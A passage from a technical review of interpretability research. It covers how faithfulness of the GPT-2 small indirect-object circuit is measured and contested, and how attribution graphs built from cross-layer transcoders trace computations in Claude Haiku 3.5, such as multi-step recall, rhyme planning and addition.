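estimated effect = (activation on the three-name sentence − normal activation) · gradient of the score.

The estimate is quick but can be badly wrong. In a hypothetical case, an activation that feeds into a ReLU is −1 normally and 3 on the three-name sentence. The gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although the swap raises the output by 3. EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Here the slope is 1 for three quarters of the way from −1 to 3 and zero for the rest, so the average slope is 0.75. Multiplying that by the change of 4 in the activation gives the correct effect of 3.

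Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 so that researchers could compare such methods on the same tasks and models. It doesn't judge a circuit at a single size. As *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* describes, the benchmark keeps between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and measures faithfulness at each size as

F = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) ÷ (full model's score − empty circuit's score).

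The benchmark summarises F with two numbers. The first is the area under the curve of F, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which grows with any departure from the model. A circuit without the Negative Name Movers may have an F above 1, which improves its first score and worsens its second. Researchers who use the benchmark therefore have to decide whether they want the parts that help with a task or all the parts that influence it.

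### How the score depends on the measurement

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recomputed the 2022 circuit's faithfulness score of 87% under different methodological choices that each looked reasonable. The 2022 team had ablated whole heads at specific token positions, using averages over about seven three-name sentences per template.

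- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Using activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average lowered it.
- Ignoring token positions lowered it.
- Averaging over more three-name sentences raised it.
- Sentences that name the subject first scored higher than sentences that name the indirect object first.

The circuit's score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. If the model's logit differences on two sentences were 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's were 3 and 1, averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, would give 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging would give (75% + 200%) ÷ 2, or 138%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real sentences.

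Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that anyone who describes a circuit by its edges and token positions should test it that way. When they did so, the median score was well over 100%, which is a problem for the 2022 account. The circuit, tested as described, typically favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it must lack something that weakens this preference in the model.

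Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. If the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, it is better to replace activations with zeros than with averages over three-name sentences, because the averages preserve that information.

Miller and colleagues showed with a compiled transformer that the correct circuit depends on whether edges are tested by swapping in values from another input or by setting them to zero. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of its edges carries only information about position. That information is the same for every input of a given length, so swapping doesn't change it and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero removes the information and breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had searched by swapping but compared their results with a reference circuit that is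 correct for zeroing. When the reference circuit matched the search method, ACDC and two rival methods all recovered it perfectly.

A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers state how they ablated the model. The best circuit depends on the ablation method as well as the set of sentences.

### Failures on single sentences

Errors on individual sentences can cancel out in an average. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely across sentences even with the method fixed, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The percentage becomes very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. They recommended checking the worst case as well as the average.

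In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) combined 1,000 test sentences with 1,000 three-name sentences to make a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the indirect-object circuit on the test sentence, with the activations outside the circuit taken from the three-name sentence, and measured the KL divergence from the full model. The average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. A circuit for another GPT-2 small task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, did much better, with an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31.

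The worst sentence is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction is "Tiffany" by a wide margin, while the circuit's is "them", and neither name is among the circuit's top three. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The list is weak evidence for this, since it contains only six different sentences and the other four pairs are about basketballs.

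The test was also severe. The three-name sentence could mention a different place and object, whereas earlier studies had changed only the names. The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, but the 2022 circuit explains only why the model ranks one name above the other, so preferring "them" to any name is arguably outside its scope. However, when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched the places and objects, the average improved but the worst cases were still 15 standard deviations from the average. In those cases the circuit often failed at the task itself, either repeating the subject or taking a name from the three-name sentence.

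Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) developed formal hypothesis tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Wang and colleagues had used similar criteria but had no rule for deciding when a circuit came close enough to meeting them.

### Sentences with extra names

Wang and colleagues had caused the model to make errors by mentioning the indirect object a second time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the original circuit does better than the full model on sentences where the indirect object appears two or three times.

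The circuit succeeds for a bad reason, which the researchers call S2 Hacking. S2, the second mention of the subject, is the only token that still sends real information to the Duplicate Token heads, because averages replace the input from every other token. The heads can therefore detect that "John" occurs twice but not that "Mary" does, so the repeated "Mary" no longer interferes. In effect, the choice of token positions gives the circuit part of the answer.

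The researchers then restored some of the missing paths. Adding ten edges from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model's behaviour on sentences that contain the name twice, and adding another ten did the same for sentences with a third mention. They didn't have to replace any heads, because the model used every component of the original circuit on the new sentences.

The 26 heads seem to do similar work on sentences nobody considered when identifying them, but the positions listed for them fit only the original templates. An explanation that holds beyond those templates would have to describe what a head does with any repeated name.

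### One circuit or several

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces a circuit for each sentence separately instead of averaging over sentences. The method needs one run of the model and no three-name sentences. For a head that attends from one token to another, it splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components, then splits each contribution along the directions that the head's query-key matrix responds to. It removes the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that made the head attend there, and the method traces each one back in the same way.

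The circuits in GPT-2 small depended heavily on the order of the two names. Heads received systematically different signals in different groups of sentences, so the model seems to have more than one way of identifying the indirect object. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the 2022 circuit scores differently on the two name orders. In Pythia-160M, smaller wording changes mattered more. When the researchers gave models the task in several languages, the components stayed largely the same, but the signals often differed.

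In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They wrote seven versions of the indirect-object task, varying the number of people, the grammar, or whether the sentence used names or single letters. For each version, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit of 5% of the model's edges, then ran it on related versions. In GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of versions. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version, and in the seventh, neither did.

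Rai and colleagues interpret such failures as signs of different mechanisms within a task. They acknowledge that when transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may instead include the other. The sentences with extra names show how this can happen when the heads stay the same and only some edges are new. Edge overlap doesn't establish whether the mechanisms differ either. Across all their tasks and models, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both.

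They found a more serious problem for the standard method when they mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the box questions and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the two are clearly different. Yet the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A high faithfulness score therefore can't show that a circuit is one mechanism. To test that, researchers have to split the data and check whether each part gives a similar circuit.

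A high score doesn't single out one circuit either. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, needed fewer than 270 edges to reach a faithfulness of 1.00 on the indirect-object task, while EAP-IG reached 0.91 with 6,498. Treating each circuit as the explanation of the task gives very different explanations.

### The model's mistakes

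If a circuit explains how a model chooses between two names, it should also choose wrongly where the model does. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, from September 2026, tests this on 100,000 sentences, of which GPT-2 small gets 884 wrong when it has to choose between the two names. The researchers measured how often each circuit makes the same choice as the model, separately for the model's correct answers and its errors. These are the results under mean ablation:

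| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness (F) | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (2022) | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so when the circuit disagrees with one of the model's errors, it gives the right answer. The hand-found circuit does this on about 85% of the sentences that the model it is supposed to explain gets wrong. This barely affects the average, because the model gets less than 1% of the sentences wrong.

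The circuits might fail to reproduce the model's errors only because the model made those errors by narrow margins, which any small disturbance could reverse. To check this, the researchers paired errors with correct answers that the model had given by similar margins. The hand-found circuit still matched 94.9% of those correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. The search algorithms might also have been given too few errors. When the researchers gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

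Adding parts to the hand-found circuit was more successful. A search selected 63 parts from 3,574 candidates, each an attention head at a particular token position. The circuits were tested on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the full model got wrong. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit therefore reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

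Two controls show that the extra parts do more than bias the circuit towards the wrong name. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Adding a constant to the subject's logit, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced 20%. That loss may be somewhat larger than it first appeared, since agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points on a further 5,200 sentences.

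### How an object changes the answer

The researchers traced what the added heads contribute. One of their examples is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The 2022 circuit gives the right answer, "Sara", but GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" higher.

In the 2022 account, the S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers away from the repeated "Courtney", and the object has no role. In the full model, other heads also carry information from "bone" to later positions. This changes how the S-Inhibition heads read the second "Courtney", which changes the signal they send to the Name Movers' queries. The Name Movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

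Path patching supports this account. The researchers put the altered S-Inhibition signal from the larger circuit into the Name Movers' queries in the original circuit, changing nothing else. The original circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

To test the role of the object, they gave the added heads the information those heads would have picked up if the object had been a snack, while the circuit still processed the original sentence. This restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the swap but held the S-Inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-Inhibition heads. Nobody knows which property of a bone causes the errors.

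The 2022 circuit omits a second computation, in which five first-layer heads alter how the model represents the correct name at that name's own position. This makes the Name Movers less likely to retrieve the name and a Negative Name Mover more likely to suppress it. Transferring the altered keys to the circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The circuit already includes two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, but only at S2.

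In both cases the familiar heads produce the mistake, using input that the circuit leaves out. This is a better result for the 2022 work than the 15.2% figure suggests. It also makes the examples with kisses and necklaces more interesting, because the original account gives the object no role and two independent tests now suggest it has one.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors, as a necessary but not sufficient test. A circuit could give the same wrong answers as the model for different reasons.

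### Why the published figures differ

The original 87% and the 0.956 in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* both describe the 26 heads under mean ablation. The 87% is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. The 0.956 is F, which subtracts the score of an empty circuit from both before dividing. Subtracting this baseline probably changes little, because an empty circuit receives no information about which names are in the sentence and should not consistently score one above the other. The gap more likely comes from the averages used in the ablation. The 2026 study computed them from 128 three-name sentences per template instead of about seven, and Miller and colleagues had found that larger sets raise the score.

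Accuracy figures for GPT-2 small differ even more. Wang and colleagues found that the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, and the 884 errors in 100,000 correspond to an accuracy of 99.1%. But Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). They let the model continue 300 sentences freely and counted it as correct only when the first word it wrote was the right name. The model fails this test if it writes "the", even if it ranks "Mary" far above "John".

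Most of the failures involved one object, "the keys". The model failed in 42 of 45 cases with that object, compared with 19 of 255 with the other seven. Perhaps "the keys to" leads the model to predict "the house" or "the car". In four further sets of sentences, the failure rate for "the keys" was still at least 75%. The sparse autoencoder feature most strongly associated with failure represented cryptographic keys, but removing it did not help.

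### What the 2022 team had already conceded

Wang and colleagues never presented the circuit as complete, and they reported that their own greedy search had found large gaps in it. Conmy and colleagues urged caution about treating the circuit as the correct answer, because people who work out circuits by hand often report limits to their understanding.

This is a fair defence of the original paper, though it doesn't cover all the later findings. Nothing in the 2022 tests suggested that the object matters or that the circuit would correct most of the model's mistakes. It is also a poor defence of using the circuit as an answer key, because an algorithm that found the 63 missing parts would score lower even though it explained the model better.

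## How attribution graphs are built, 2025 to 2026

The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small doesn't explain the MLP layers, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads are also too coarse a unit, since one head can do many unrelated jobs on different text. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to get around both problems by replacing the MLP neurons with learned features and tracing how those features influence one another on a single prompt. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph. They tested the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model.

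### Cross-layer transcoders

Sparse autoencoders find readable features in a network's activations, but they don't show how the network computes one feature from another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that such a feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it through an MLP layer can produce an unmanageably large circuit. They instead used a transcoder, a wider layer with few active units that is trained to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers can then trace connections between features without going through the individual neurons.

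In an ordinary transcoder, each feature writes to one layer. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained, a feature reads the residual stream at its own layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let x_ℓ be the stream at layer ℓ, y_ℓ the real MLP output there, and ŷ_ℓ the imitation. Then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ.

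The matrix E_ℓ computes the feature activations a_ℓ, and D_{k→ℓ} holds what the features of layer k write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a number alone if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. Training minimises

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖D_i‖ a_i),

where D_i is everything that feature i writes, to all layers, as one long vector, and λ and c are constants. The first term is the error of the imitation. The second is a charge for each active feature, which levels off as the feature becomes more active.

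Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, keep the graphs short because transformers often reinforce the same information in successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced these to features in the first layer and shortened the average path from the prompt to the answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

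The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer version on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same top prediction in 50% of cases. That is respectable for such a drastic change, but each layer's errors feed into the next, and a model that gets half of these tokens wrong can't explain the original's answer to a given prompt.

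The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model, which works for one prompt only:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the attention patterns and the numbers by which the normalising steps divide, and hold both fixed.
2. At every token position and layer, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation.

With the error terms included, every activation and logit matches the original model's exactly. The match follows from the construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms are specific to one input, so the match doesn't carry over to others.

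Freezing attention and normalisation makes everything between two features linear. The effect of a source feature s on a later feature t is

effect(s→t) = a_s w_st, with w_st = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t.

Here d_{s,ℓ} is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the direction that t reads, and J_ℓ sums all the paths between them through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer before t. A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of all the effects on it.

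The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens, and the edges are the effects of one node on another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where their contents came from.

### A worked example

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The table shows a much smaller version of the graph for this prompt, with four features, one error node and invented numbers.

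| From | Activation | To | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 4 | basketball feature | 1.5 | 6 |
| Error node | – | basketball feature | – | 2 |
| Sport | 3 | "say a sport" feature | 2 | 6 |
| Michael Jordan | 4 | logit of "basketball" | 0.25 | 1 |
| Basketball feature | 8 | logit of "basketball" | 0.5 | 4 |
| "Say a sport" feature | 6 | logit of "basketball" | 0.5 | 3 |

The effects on the basketball feature add up to its activation of 8, and those on the logit also add up to 8. Setting the Michael Jordan feature to zero should reduce the basketball feature to 2 and the logit to 4. If the basketball feature's threshold is above 2, the feature should switch off, leaving a logit of 3.

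Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so the next step is pruning. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues turn the effects on each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring their signs. In the example, the Michael Jordan feature supplies 1/8 of the logit directly. It also supplies 3/4 of the basketball feature, which supplies 1/2 of the logit, so its total influence is 1/8 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 1/2. The error node's influence is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. If A is the matrix of shares, the influence over paths of every length is

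A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves roughly one node in ten and one edge in 500.

### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital", each responding to different capitalisations and contexts of the word. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, so the researchers merge the features into a "supernode". They draw each supernode as a box in the published diagrams.

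The grouping relies on human judgement, and none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried could replace it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for the grouping, but on arithmetic the models' labels were too coarse to show structure researchers already knew about.

Grouping is necessary partly because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Their diagrams also leave out parts they considered necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem". They deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour the remaining boxes explain, so the diagrams have no figure comparable to the indirect-object circuit's 87%.

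### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. For the basketball prompt, they separately suppressed the group of features for Michael Jordan and the group for sport. Each time, the answer's logit changed a lot and the other group changed much less, as expected from the graph's two parallel paths.

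Three aspects of these tests make them easier to pass. The researchers often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Finally, tests of a direct edge almost always succeed. With attention frozen, changing the output of feature A shifts the input of feature B by nearly the amount in the graph, because both amounts depend on the same weights. The informative test is whether the change in B goes on to affect feature C and the answer.

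When every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts was ablated in the 18-layer model, the rank correlation between one feature's predicted influence on another and the measured effect was 0.72. The same small changes made in the original model and the local replacement model had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged significantly over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore more trustworthy over a few layers than over a long chain.

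The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the answer comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. In the worked example it would be 7/8. For a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. Sometimes error nodes hide everything of interest. When someone asked Haiku 3.5 for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

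### Whether the features belong to the model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology, because findings from either apply to the original only if the two are alike in the relevant respects. Cross-layer transcoders are particularly prone to differing from the original model because of their training loss. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a vector D_i of length √4 = 2, while four separate features of length 1 have a total length of 4. One early feature that does everything therefore adds less to the loss than a chain of features, even if the model itself works in steps.

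*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the problem on a toy network with a known multi-step circuit for a logical formula. The transcoder gave the right outputs but replaced the steps with a sum of direct links. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a mild case in the Copenhagen example. Ordinary transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, but the cross-layer graph can't show this interaction. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph is shorter but less faithful.

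It has also become less clear whether learned features are needed. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed a model's strongest neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a better attribution method and measured neurons before the layer's output matrix mixes them. For subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

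In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 ordinary public transcoders. In late layers, around half of the feature activity came from features that nearly duplicate a single neuron. Most other features did not reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In Gemma 3 4B, they also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron-like features alone, but only 0.05 for the rest.

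Learned features still do better on some specific concepts. Of 1,500 two-word phrases, 75.6% had a transcoder feature whose strongest activation fell on the phrase, and almost none had such a neuron. Neurons also become harder to interpret when weaker activations are included. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a real obstacle, but in late layers transcoders seem to reduce the problem less than one would expect from their millions of features.

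### Why a head looked where it did

The largest gap in the 2025 method comes from freezing attention. Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", a standard case of induction. The attribution graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally". Elhage and colleagues had explained this for two-layer models in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues admitted that their own result could count as "a kind of regression".

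Kamath and colleagues addressed the gap four months later with QK attributions. They start from the attention score x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where q is the position that is looking and k the one it looks at. If sparse autoencoders rewrite x_q and x_k as sums of features, with activations a_i and b_j and directions f_i and f_j, the score becomes

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

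Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, and researchers can list the pairs in order of size.

For "Aunt Sally", the feature pairs recover both halves of the induction circuit. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles that precede names. These heads carry forward the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the final "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads match against at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

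The mechanism has the same two stages as in a two-layer model, but it matches partly on meaning. For example, the model completes "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary" with "Sue". One strong pair here is literal ("Mary" with "token after Mary"), and another concerns names of aunts and uncles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the literal pair has activations of 3 and 2 and a weight of 1, and the other pair has activations of 2 and 1 and a weight of 1.5. If the cross-pairs contribute nothing, the score is 6 + 3 = 9, and two thirds of it comes from the literal match. The cross-pairs contributed little in the real model, too.

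To get these effects, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the other heads' attention, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, so self-repair probably occurs here, as it did in GPT-2. They left out the effect of position, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku 3.5 answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another that does so when they clash. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' input flipped the answer to "No". The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. In a multiple-choice question, heads find the right option by attending to "correct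 answer" features, but error nodes hid much of how the model computes those features.

To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues drew edges only between neighbouring layers, using a sparse autoencoder at each, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. This lets them calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, but effects that pass through an MLP layer are no longer linear. Avoiding that nonlinearity was the main reason for using transcoders. Another limitation is that QK attributions explain attention scores, not the final attention weights, because the softmax computes each weight from the scores at all positions.

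### One prompt or a whole task

In a 2025 report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The indirect-object circuit has nearly the opposite strengths, since it describes a general algorithm better than it describes the computation on a single prompt.

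Wang and colleagues relied on comparisons with three-name sentences, so their circuit can't explain why GPT-2 small predicts a name at all. An attribution graph needs no second prompt and can include the features that lead the model to predict a name. Researchers also don't have to assume that the model uses the same mechanism for every sentence, and they can make a graph for a sentence that the model gets wrong.

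Wang and colleagues could measure their circuit on thousands of sentences, and it might have scored poorly. A single attribution graph doesn't show how often a mechanism occurs, and researchers can choose prompts whose graphs are easy to read. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention wasn't central. A graph shows only active features, so the team compared pairs of prompts, much as the earlier circuit researchers had done, to find features that matter because something has suppressed them.

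Combining many graphs might not recover a general algorithm either. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. Sparse autoencoders similarly split up the loop of curve orientations in InceptionV1.

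Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the transcoder's weights directly, since these are the same for every prompt. For addition, most connections made sense. Across all text, many of the largest weights linked features that are never active together, so those weights have no effect on what the model does.

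## Attribution-graph studies of Claude, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic published its method for building attribution graphs together with a set of results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe ten case studies of Claude Haiku 3.5. They decided how to group each graph's features before testing the groups in the model itself, and they consider changes in the model's answer the best evidence.

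### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku 3.5 completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at 98% probability. It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin that skips the state.

The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate a group of features about Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capital cities. Both groups raise the score of "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features, which promote that word. The shortcut is a direct edge from Dallas to the "say Austin" features.

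Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to −2 times their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged. The model's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are state capitals but not the capital of Texas. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features instead, the model stopped naming capitals and its most likely next word was "Texas".

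In a stricter test, they replaced the Texas features with features taken from similar prompts about other places. The word "Dallas" stayed in the prompt throughout. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Features put in place of Texas | Taken from a prompt about | Strength | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
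| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce these answers, so the model must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. The intervention had to be four times as strong for places other than US states, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the circuit.

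The experiments don't show how much of the ordinary answer comes through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut. Inhibiting the Texas features cut the probability of "Austin" to a few per cent. But the inhibition set those features to −2 times their normal value, which pushes against "Austin" as well as removing the Texas step.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku 3.5 continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traces "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

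To test this, the researchers changed features at the line break, kept the text up to "starving" fixed, and recorded how the model finished the line:

| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", add "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |
| Replace the "it" sound with an "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

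Adding "green" at other positions had no effect.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit". When they injected "green" and let the model write the whole line 500 times, 73% of the lines ended in "green". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. That figure may be too high, since one of the lines printed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

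Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. This is a poor estimate of how often the model plans, because in the other half the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The model also does not hold to a single plan. When it wrote the second line freely, only 22% of the lines ended in "rabbit", while 34% ended in "habit" and 34% in "it".

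In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen later used transcoder circuits to look for planning. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they require that a model predict the planned word before writing it and that this prediction causally affect what it writes. The experiments on the carrot poem meet both conditions. But if planning emerges with scale, a result for Haiku 3.5 may not hold for smaller models.

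### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku 3.5 completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" by estimating the sum roughly and working out its last digit exactly, in parallel. For the estimate, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining these two results gives 95.

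The exact route runs through what the researchers call lookup-table features, which respond to particular pairs of digits, such as a 6 and a 9. A network of this kind needs some such intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly receives one contribution from each:

p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b).

It follows that

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4).

Suppose a feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, which both make 5. Its inputs for these two pairs are above the threshold, and they have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of those must then be above the threshold too, so the feature can't cleanly detect sums equal to 5. Features for particular pairs avoid the problem, and a later feature can combine them.

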